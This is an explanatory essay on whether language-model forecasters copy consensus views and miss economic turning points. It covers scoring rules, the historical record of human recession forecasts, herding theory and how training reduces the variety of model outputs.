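# Will language model forecasters follow the consensus and miss turning points?

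## What herding is, what a missed turning point is, and how forecasts are scored

Language model forecasters are systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok used to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a country will enter a recession, who will win an election or how far a disease will spread. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a leading public test of them, an ongoing contest called ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems in the contest were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Good Judgment, a firm with a stake in human forecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results in the comparison date only from 2024, and the Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable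 over time.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a forecaster predicts the rare moments when a trend breaks. Human forecasters often cluster around a shared view and are late to see recessions and crashes. Language models are trained on text that records those views, and they are often shown the consensus, meaning a group's central forecast at a given moment, before they give their own. They may therefore repeat the consensus and give too little probability to abrupt change.

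For example, in November 2026 the consensus was that the US economy would grow 2.2% in 2027, and a New York Fed measure based on Treasury yields put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4%, as Pringle reported in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (2026). Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, warned in the same article that AI debt and weak hiring by small firms were setting up a "deeper and more painful" downturn, but even he expected 2027 to be a strong year.

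Suppose someone had asked a language model that week for the chance of a recession before October 2027, and the model had searched the news, found these figures and answered 12%. It might have weighed the evidence or just copied a number. If a recession does come, 12% could have been a bad forecast or a sound forecast of an unlikely event.

### How a language model produces a forecast

Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a large body of text, which gives a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, which gives an instruct model. Part of this second stage uses preference feedback, which moves the model toward answers that human raters, or a model that predicts their ratings, score highly. The second stage may also pull forecasts toward the consensus, but that has to be tested separately.

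In the simplest case, a language model's forecast is its reply to a prompt. One prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the Prophet Arena benchmark, supplies a ranked list of sources with summaries and expert notes. The model must give a probability between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, with a three-sentence rationale.

Stronger systems use scaffolding, which leads the model through a longer process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate by the forecasting platform Metaculus that scaffolding was equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models. In a simple version, xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight of its forecasts, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The company Cassi built a more elaborate system in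 which models write sub-questions and search queries, several models forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that merges the work of several searching agents and then applies Platt scaling, a statistical correction that can push probabilities away from 50%.

How a system combines its runs strongly affects how much weight an unusual forecast gets. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tests forecasting systems against a planted fake news article, and includes one design that reports the median of eight forecasts and another that reports their mean. The system in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) writes an outside view, an inside view and a contrarian view, and averages their forecasts in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If three runs put the chance of a recession at 2%, 5% and 40%, the median is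 5%, the log-odds average is about 8% and the plain mean is about 16%. The 40% run pulls the mean up to about three times the median, which would still be 5% if that run had given 6%.

The crowd price, the probability implied by a prediction market or forecasting platform, can enter a language model's forecast at nearly every step. It may be in the training text or turn up in a search, and the system in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* deliberately looks for existing forecasts.

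### Herding and justified agreement

Herding is moving one's forecast further toward the consensus than one's own information justifies. Some movement is usually right, because a consensus contains information. In an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts across 12 domains, crowd forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

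Suppose a forecaster's own reading of credit data suggests a 30% chance of recession, while the crowd price is 12%. If the crowd's evidence deserves three times the weight of the forecaster's own, a simple weighted average gives 16.5%. Moving from 30% to 16.5% is justified agreement, and moving all the way to 12% is herding by 4.5 points. A forecaster with no evidence of their own would be right to answer 12%, though, and an observer who saw only that answer could not tell whether it came from herding. Closeness to the crowd is therefore weak evidence of herding unless the observer also knows how informative the forecaster's private evidence was.

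Cassi's system shows the benefit of taking the market price into account. On questions from prediction platforms, it compares its forecast with the market price and lets a model reconsider if the two differ a lot. Bastani and colleagues report that the version with this step had an error score nearly 0.01 lower than the version without it, at a time when the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters was only 0.017. This improvement is an average over many questions, and the market was presumably about right on most of them, so it doesn't show whether the system deferred too readily in the few cases where the market was badly wrong.

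Access to the crowd's forecasts also makes it harder to compare these systems with people. A system that finds the current market price can match the human crowd by repeating it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out this problem and proposes that benchmarks instead measure a system's edge over the crowd.

### Missed turning points and unlucky forecasts

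A turning point is a date when a trend reverses, breaks or sharply accelerates. Some turning points are also regime changes, which are lasting changes in the process that produces the data, so that past patterns stop holding. For example, a currency reform that ends a hyperinflation is a regime change, while a brief recession with a full recovery may be only a turning point.

The wording of a question determines what counts as the event. For 2025, the prediction market Kalshi paid out on a "recession" only after two consecutive quarters of negative growth. Polymarket paid out on either that or an official declaration that the economy had peaked. A forecaster might foresee a downturn correctly and still lose under one of these rules. Polymarket's condition is easier to meet, so its price should be at least as high as Kalshi's. Econbrowser's *"Recession" Odds* found the two markets' odds very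 similar.

Even when an event has clearly happened, a forecast of 5% was not an error if events of that sort happen 5% of the time. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI had done so by late November. That miss alone proves little, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and a run of misses in one direction is much harder to attribute to luck. If twenty independent events each had a 5% chance, four or more would happen less than 2% of the time.

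Treating the forecasts as independent is a large assumption. One financial crash can decide dozens of forecasts about jobs, prices and elections, and if those forecasts miss because of the crash, the misses are closer to a single piece of evidence than to many separate ones.

The usual check on a long record is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 10% of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Calibration is worth having but is not enough. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified any likely winners. Another forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest, is far more useful but worse calibrated on those 100 questions.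 Similarly, someone who forecasts the base rate of recessions every year, meaning how often they happened in comparable past years, can be well calibrated for decades without ever warning of one.

### Why the best forecasts look timid

Even a forecaster who makes perfect use of the evidence will seem too cautious next to what happens. Let Y be the outcome and X the evidence. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is E[Y|X], the average outcome given that evidence, and the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

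Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

The last term is the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. It cannot be negative, so Var(E[Y|X]) is at most Var(Y). The best forecasts therefore vary less than the outcomes unless the evidence fully determines the outcome.

Suppose an economy grows 3% in a normal year and shrinks 2% in a recession, with a 30% chance of recession each year. If forecasters can't tell which years are more likely to bring a recession, their best growth forecast is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.5% every year, even though growth is never 1.5%. Now suppose they have evidence that implies a 10% chance of recession in half of all years and a 50% chance in the other half. The best forecasts become 2.5% and 0.5%. The variance of these forecasts is 1, while the variance of actual growth is 5.25. The best forecasts never predict that the economy will shrink, although it does so in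 three years out of ten.

Real surveys look much the same. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median growth forecasts of 32 economists were between 2.1% and 2.5% for each of the next five quarters. The economists also put the risk of a negative quarter at 13.3% for the current quarter and at 20% to 22% for each of the four after it. These five risks add up to about one, so the panel expected about one contracting quarter among the five, even though its median path contained none. Chinn (2026) noted in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* that the following survey again combined continued growth with a low probability of contraction. A smooth central path therefore doesn't prove that forecasters are herding or overlooking risk, so tests should examine their probabilities.

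### Scoring rules

Researchers evaluate probability forecasts with strictly proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score only when they report what they believe. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, fails this condition because it scores forecasts of 1%, 10% and 30% the same.

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of recession scores 0.49 if the recession comes and 0.09 if it does not. If the true chance is 30%, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while a 10% forecast has an expected score of 0.25. But the 10% forecast scores better in every year without a recession, which is seven years out of ten on average, so over a short record someone who understates the risk can easily look like the better forecaster.

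ForecastBench converts such scores to a scale that is easier to interpret. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a perfect forecaster would get 100 and someone who always answered 50% would get 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

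The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome: y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its best value is zero, and all other values are negative. With natural logarithms, a 30% forecast scores −1.20 if the recession comes and −0.36 if it does not. The two rules differ most when the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability near zero, because the log score then falls without limit.

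| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

When the event happens, the forecaster who said 1% has a Brier score only about a fifth worse than the one who said 10%, but a log score twice as bad. A forecast of exactly zero gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinitely bad log score. The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. If such events happen 5% of the time, always saying 1% gives a better average Brier score than always saying 10%, but a worse average log score. The log score also has a drawback, because platforms sometimes settle questions wrongly. Paleka and colleagues show that such mistakes can make forecasters score better by staying away from 0 and 1, whatever they believe.

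They also show that rare events have little effect on an average Brier score. Take 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Turning points are mostly rare events, so a leaderboard based on average Brier scores can hide whether a forecaster is good at predicting them.

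For numerical outcomes such as growth or case counts, researchers use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least the actual outcome y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, and lower is again better. In the imaginary economy, the forecast assigns a 30% chance to −2% growth and a 70% chance to +3% growth. If the recession comes, the Brier score is 0.49 at every threshold between those values. The values are five percentage points apart, so the CRPS is 5 × 0.49 = 2.45. In a normal year it is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45.

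In practice models usually state a few quantiles. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ask for five, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and draw straight lines between them. They use CRPS because a score based on a single threshold can miss how far off a forecast is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of 1,000 epidemic cases a day and a 10% chance of 10,000, and the actual figure is 1,000. The Brier score on the question "more than 5,000?" is 0.01, and the CRPS is 90. If the forecaster had put the 10% on one million cases instead, the Brier score would still be 0.01, but the CRPS would be 9,990.

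### Three separate failures

A language model can miss a turning point by copying the crowd. For example, it might be given a market price of 12% and forecast close to 12% regardless of the other evidence. An experimenter can test for this by changing the price, keeping the other evidence the same, and checking whether the forecast moves more than the crowd's past accuracy justifies.

Language models can make the same errors even when none of them sees a crowd price. Models trained on much of the same text may misjudge an event in the same direction, and people can then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Averaging their forecasts reduces only the errors they don't share.

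A model can extend a trend past its turning point even when it sees only numbers and no other forecasts. Merrill and colleagues showed models unlabeled data from the rising phase of simulated epidemics. The more capable models recognized the exponential growth and raised the top of their forecast range to match, far above where cases stood after an intervention reversed the trend. A model that makes this error expects a lot of change but misses the reversal, whereas one that copies a calm consensus expects too little change. Advice to be bolder might help a model that copies the consensus, but it would probably make a model that extends the trend worse.

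## The record of human forecasters at turning points

Language models learn from text that includes decades of forecasts by economists, who rarely saw a recession coming. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with the average forecast from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys private forecasters. The paper counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. In April of the year before each recession, the average forecast was for falling output in only five of the 153 cases.

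| Forecast made in | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 |

Even in October of the recession year, with most of the year gone, the consensus still showed growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

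Earlier studies of the same surveys found similar results. Loungani (2000), in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, called forecasters' record of failing to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, cite a later count by Loungani in which consensus forecasts made in April of the preceding year missed 70 of 72 recessions. The exceptions were Russia and Ukraine in 1996. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, report Ahir and Loungani's finding that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 national recessions of 2008 and 2009 by the end of the preceding year. These studies share a data source and overlap in time, so they are closer to one long record than to several independent ones.

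Older American forecasts show the same pattern, though the samples are small. Zarnowitz's *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?* includes ten forecasts for 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, all years when US output fell. Eight of the ten predicted continued growth.

### How much of the record is error

A count of missed recessions makes forecasters look worse than they were, since even the best growth forecast can be positive when the risk of recession is high. The false alarms also suggest that economists had little evidence to use at long range. In April of the year before, the consensus predicted 13 recessions, and only five of them happened. If forecasters had had good evidence and predicted recessions only in the safest cases, more of those predictions should have come true.

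Forecasters' revisions are better evidence of a fault. If a forecast already uses all the available information, nobody can predict which way it will move next. An and colleagues found that revisions were predictable. When the consensus for a given year fell by one point between October and April, it fell on average by another 0.35 points by the following October. Loungani and Rodriguez (2008), in *Economic Forecasts*, also found very smooth revisions in 14 major economies, and reported that forecasters were slow to absorb news from abroad.

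Recoveries are turning points too, and economists predict them well. In 26 industrialized countries, growth forecasts made in April of the year before a recovery averaged 2.1%, and actual growth averaged 2%. Loungani and Trehan explain that forecasters assume a recession will be over within a year, which is usually right. It was wrong in Britain in 1991–92, when forecasters kept expecting a normal 1992 until the middle of that year. Expecting next year to be normal therefore produces good forecasts of recoveries and bad forecasts of recessions. A test that mixed recoveries and recessions could make a forecaster who simply expects normal years look skilled.

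Economists also miss booms, which a dislike of giving bad news can't explain. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of such years, the consensus growth forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low.

### Information cascades

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which people sensibly ignore their own information and follow those who chose before them.

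Suppose a recession and continued growth are equally likely, and each forecaster privately sees a signal that is right 70% of the time. The forecasters announce "recession" or "growth" one after another. The first two see signals of growth and say so. The third sees a signal of recession. The two announcements favor growth by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, while the third forecaster's own signal favors recession by only 2.3 to 1. Growth is still more than twice as likely, so the third forecaster announces growth. The fourth learns nothing from this, because the third would have announced growth after either signal. The fourth and all later forecasters are therefore in the same position as the third, and they all announce growth, however many of them see signals of recession.

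If a recession is coming, the first two signals are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise, assuming that forecasters with evenly balanced evidence follow their own signal, the two announcements cancel out and the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer about 15.5% of the time (0.09/0.58). If 21 forecasters pooled their private signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

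This problem is worse when the event is rare. If the chance of recession is 12%, as in the 63 countries, one signal of recession raises it to 24%, so even the first forecaster would still predict growth. Three such signals together would raise it to 63%, but nobody would learn of them because each forecaster would announce only a prediction of growth.

The trap depends on crude announcements. A first forecaster who said "24%" would reveal the signal, and later forecasters could add their own evidence to it. Professional forecasters publish numbers and revise them every month, so pure cascades probably explain only a small part of their record. But a single published consensus figure partly restores the problem, because a reader can't tell how many independent pieces of evidence it reflects.

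### Reputation

Forecasters may also follow others to protect their reputations. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model, able people receive similar signals because their signals reflect the same truth, while less able people receive noise. Clients can't observe ability directly. They can blame an unforeseeable shock if the whole profession misses a recession, but they will suspect low ability if one economist alone predicts a recession that never comes. An economist who doubts the consensus therefore has a reason to repeat it.

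A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster gains 1 point for being right with the crowd and loses 2 for being wrong with it, but gains 5 for being right alone and loses 10 for being wrong alone. Predicting a recession alone is then the better choice only if the chance of one is above 61%. An economist who put the chance at 55% would still publish a forecast of growth.

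Victor Zarnowitz, who studied forecasting records for decades, wrote that predicting a downturn "is always unpopular" and that doing so too early and ahead of others can harm forecasters and their customers (Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*). Forecasts of a recovery are welcome.

The more direct evidence comes from analysts who predict company earnings. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses brokerage mergers as a natural experiment, since they change the number of analysts covering a company, and finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy.

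Reputation is harder to blame for the missed recessions. The International Monetary Fund doesn't sell forecasts to clients who want good news, yet it predicted only six of the same 153 recessions by April of the year before each one. An and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the IMF's errors and those of the private consensus. IMF economists have reputations too, but it would be odd if incentives alone led forecasters with such different employers to make such similar errors.

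### Slow updating

A group can be late even when nobody copies anyone and nobody is afraid. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, sets out two models of this kind, both of which Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko have tested. With sticky information, only some forecasters update in any period, so the average always includes some old forecasts. With noisy information, everyone updates but sees the economy only through unreliable readings, and so moves only part of the way toward each new one:

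new forecast = old forecast + G × (new reading − old forecast)

G is between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the readings are noisier. Suppose growth falls from 3% to −2% and stays there, and G is 0.4. The average forecast goes from 3% to 1%, then to −0.2%, then to −0.9%. Each forecaster is right to be cautious, because one bad reading may be a fluke. Averaging over a large panel cancels out the flukes but not the caution, so the average forecast lags behind actual growth even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

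In this example, each revision is 1 − G, or 0.6, times the one before. On this model, the 0.35 that An and colleagues measured would mean that forecasters took in about 65% of the news every six months. In recession years the 0.35 figure dropped to about 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so forecasters seem to update faster once a recession is under way, though by then their forecasts are far behind the news.

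Averaging forecasts also adds to the delay. Every forecaster starts from the same public information, so the average includes it once per person, but it includes each private signal only once. Ferderer and Freedman describe this as a public knowledge bias. It would appear in any average of forecasts that start from the same information.

### Shared methods

Using the same tools can also make forecasters too alike. For any group, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose growth turns out to be zero. If two economists forecast 1% and 3%, their squared errors are 1 and 9, and their consensus of 2% has a squared error of 4. If they forecast −1% and 3%, their squared errors are still 1 and 9, but their consensus of 1% has a squared error of 1.

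Ferderer and Freedman used this identity to look for herding in the Blue Chip survey of American forecasters. Disagreement and consensus errors should rise and fall together if uncertainty changes over time, but errors should grow as disagreement shrinks if herding changes instead. From 1977 to 2011, disagreement, measured by the variance of the growth forecasts, fell by more than 70%, while the consensus for 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate.

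This apparent herding may have had little to do with deliberate imitation. Ferderer and Freedman point to growing agreement among macroeconomists, shrinking rewards for the most accurate forecaster, and cheap computer models. By the early 1990s one successful firm, Laurence H. Meyer & Associates, was sharing its model openly and encouraging others to start from the Blue Chip consensus. Ferderer and Freedman admit that this part of their evidence is largely anecdotal. The 2008 recession also falls near the end of their data, and one large shock that everyone missed could account for some of the result.

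### How to test for herding

Agreement alone doesn't prove herding, so Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test based on the direction of forecast errors. If a forecaster honestly reports their median, the outcome should be equally likely to land above or below it, whether the forecast is above or below the consensus.

An economist might expect 1% growth when the consensus is 2%. If the economist publishes 1.5% to be closer to the consensus, growth will fall short of the forecast more than half the time. Growth will exceed the forecast more than half the time if the economist instead exaggerates the disagreement and publishes 0.5%.

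The test statistic, S, is the average of the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share of forecasts below it that turned out too low. S should be 0.5 for honest forecasters, lower for those who herd, and higher for those who exaggerate their differences from the consensus, which economists call anti-herding.

Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that hit everyone. If an unexpected recession makes 80% of the high forecasts too high and only 20% of the low forecasts too low, S is still 0.5. But for the same reason, S doesn't measure whether a panel foresaw the recession. If twenty economists exaggerated their disagreements but all forecast growth between 2% and 4%, and output then fell by 2%, S would indicate anti-herding even though they all missed the turning point.

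Studies that test for herding often do not find it. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that earnings analysts on average give their private information more weight than it deserves, especially when they are more optimistic than the consensus. Clements found no support for herding in US survey forecasts of inflation and growth from 1981 to 2013.

The largest recent study, *Herding in the foreign exchange market* (Allayioti and Garratt, European Central Bank working paper, 2026), examined forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, using data to the end of 2024. A typical currency had 40 to 50 forecasters. About 77% of forecasters had an S above 0.5. A related test checks whether forecasters who are above the consensus also tend to be too high. In the paper's tables, about half of the results for individual forecasters indicate anti-herding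 and about 2% indicate herding, but its text gives 31% and 18%, respectively.

Another of Allayioti and Garratt's tests had nearly the opposite result. It checks whether forecasters who differ from the consensus later move back toward it, and it indicated herding in about 89% of cases. The share fell to 46% when they assumed that forecasters could see only an older consensus.

Clements had shown how random noise can produce such a pattern. A forecaster whose honest view equals the consensus of 2% might publish 3% because of a passing misjudgment. The 3% will probably prove too high, which counts as anti-herding. The next month the misjudgment is gone and the forecast returns to 2%, which counts as herding, even though the forecaster paid no attention to anyone else in either month.

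Allayioti and Garratt conclude that real herding is unlikely in this market, and that currency strategists may exaggerate to stand out. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but the evidence for deliberate exaggeration is weaker than the evidence against herding, since noise or overconfidence would also push S above 0.5. The forecasters' independence did not make them accurate, as more than 90% of them did worse than a forecast of no change at horizons of one to six months.

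All these tests use single-number forecasts, and herding may look different in probability forecasts. In the theoretical model of *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, experts who herd place their forecasts too close together but make their ranges too wide. A forecaster could therefore center a forecast on the consensus and still give a crash a substantial probability.

### Which mechanisms need a human motive

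Fear for one's reputation doesn't apply to a language model, which has no job or clients to lose, though preference feedback could have a similar effect if raters favor conventional answers. A model could also learn caution from the forecasts that cautious people publish. If an economist privately expects a recession but publishes a forecast of growth, the training text includes only the published forecast.

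A cascade requires no motive and can happen to any forecaster who gives weight to other people's forecasts. Researchers have run cascade experiments on language models. Noisy information is just as general a problem, because a model also has to decide whether a weak jobs report is a fluke. A model that can't search the web has a rough equivalent of sticky information, because it knows nothing about events after its training data ends.

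Zarnowitz's comparisons include an early automated forecaster, a vector autoregression. This statistical model predicts each economic series from the past values of all of them, with no human adjustment. For forecasts of real growth made within two quarters of a turning point between 1970 and 1983, its typical error was 3.9 percentage points. Three commercial forecasting services, whose economists adjusted their models by judgment, had errors of 3.3 to 3.6 points. The vector autoregression was no more accurate even though neither concern for reputation nor other people's forecasts could influence it, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the data and in relying on past patterns.

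Some economists exaggerate how much they differ from other forecasters to attract publicity or clients. This can make their own forecasts worse, but it widens the range of forecasts and can make the panel's average better. Language models may lack this motive to stand out, and if they learned from much of the same text, their forecasts would tend to be alike, as if they came from economists who all ran the same software.

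## How training could pass the consensus on

A language model could pick up the consensus during pretraining, because the text it learns to predict includes decades of cautious forecasts. It could also pick it up from preference feedback, because raters may prefer answers that sound familiar.

### Learning to predict text

In the first stage, the network gives a probability to each possible next word. Training lowers its cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If p is the true distribution of what people write in some context, the average comes to

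H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore reproduces what people wrote in the same proportions. If nine writers in ten expected growth and one in ten expected a recession, the model should give a recession a probability of 10%. A model that gave it 1% would have an average loss of 0.47 instead of 0.33.

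Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a guarantee about the variety of a model's answers. They measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which is 82% for a 90/10 split. They prove that the model's chance of a match differs from the true chance by at most the square root of the KL divergence, so a model close to the best possible loss can't have lost much variety. They also trained four instruct models on answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents' answers did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate.

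Training a model to imitate text therefore need not erase dissent, but it protects rare views least. If a view appears 10% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the average loss rises by 0.14. If a view appears 1% of the time and the model gives it 0.1%, the loss rises by only 0.014. The method of choosing answers also matters, because a model that has learned a 90/10 split will give the minority view in about one answer in ten if it samples at random, but never if it always picks the most likely answer.

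A model that perfectly imitates its training text also copies the writers' mistakes. If it perfectly imitated the year-ahead April forecasts that An and colleagues studied, it would predict a recession 1% of the time, although recessions happened 12% of the time. But the training text also contains later histories and statistics that give the true base rate, so the model's answer may depend on whether the question reads more like a bank's outlook or a table of past recessions.

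Text can also mislead in the other direction, because people write far more about crashes than about quiet years. A small experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggests that models copy how often people mention things. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with a probability for each. The stated probabilities had a KL divergence of about 0.14 to 0.15 from the states' frequencies in a large collection of web pages, compared with 0.44 for an even split. *Verbalized Sampling* calls this a proof of concept on a toy task, and naming a state has no right answer. But a model that answered a question about the most likely financial crises the same way would report the crises people write about most.

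### Preference feedback

In the usual form of preference feedback, the model that predicts people's ratings is called a reward model. Developers adjust the language model to earn a high reward r(x, y) for its answer y to prompt x, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The new model π should maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. To find the optimum, define

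π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. Only the last term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π*. The new distribution is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). A common shortcut called direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

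Zhang and colleagues argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They measure how familiar an answer is by the probability the original model gave it, and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (They include a noise term, which cancels out.) Substituting this into the optimum gives

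π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The bias raises the original model's probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose that model expresses the majority view 90% of the time and a minority view of equal merit 10% of the time. If α/β is 1, the bias squares both probabilities, giving 0.81 and 0.01. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 98.8% and 1.2%.

| Minority share before | α/β = 0.5 | α/β = 1 | α/β = 2 |
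|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 31% | 23% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |

An even split would stay even, while the rarest views would shrink the most. A minority view can keep its share if raters think it is better, though in the 90/10 example with α/β at 1, it would need a reward advantage of about 2.2β. But raters who compare two outlooks for next year's economy can't know which will be right, so they can reward only how convincing each one sounds. Training on real outcomes would avoid that problem.

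To check that α is positive, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 42% to 47%. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

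Those estimates can't be used directly in the table above, because they use the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate a preference for familiar text, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful. The evidence supports the direction of the effect, but the shift from 90/10 to 99/1 is only an illustration.

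A small β also worsens the narrowing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty can lead a model to concentrate on ever fewer of the valid answers, even when the reward only marks answers as valid or invalid. So replacing raters with an objective test would not guarantee that a model keeps its variety.

### How much variety models lose

Training can make a model's answers much less varied, at least in creative writing. *Verbalized Sampling* measures how much the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model differ in meaning over the course of its training. The score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO.

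Preference feedback isn't the only cause of lost variety, and may not be the main one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. Before DPO, developers usually train a model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In a version built for step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO only 4%. In a general instruct version, the losses were 38% and 23%. The reasoning version had learned from the answers of just two other models, which may explain why it lost so much during supervised fine-tuning.

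Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Their vocabulary stayed varied while the meaning narrowed, so a casual reader could miss the loss. Some of the narrowing was useful because it removed wrong answers. Correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost variety on one set of programming tasks, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

Models from different developers also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

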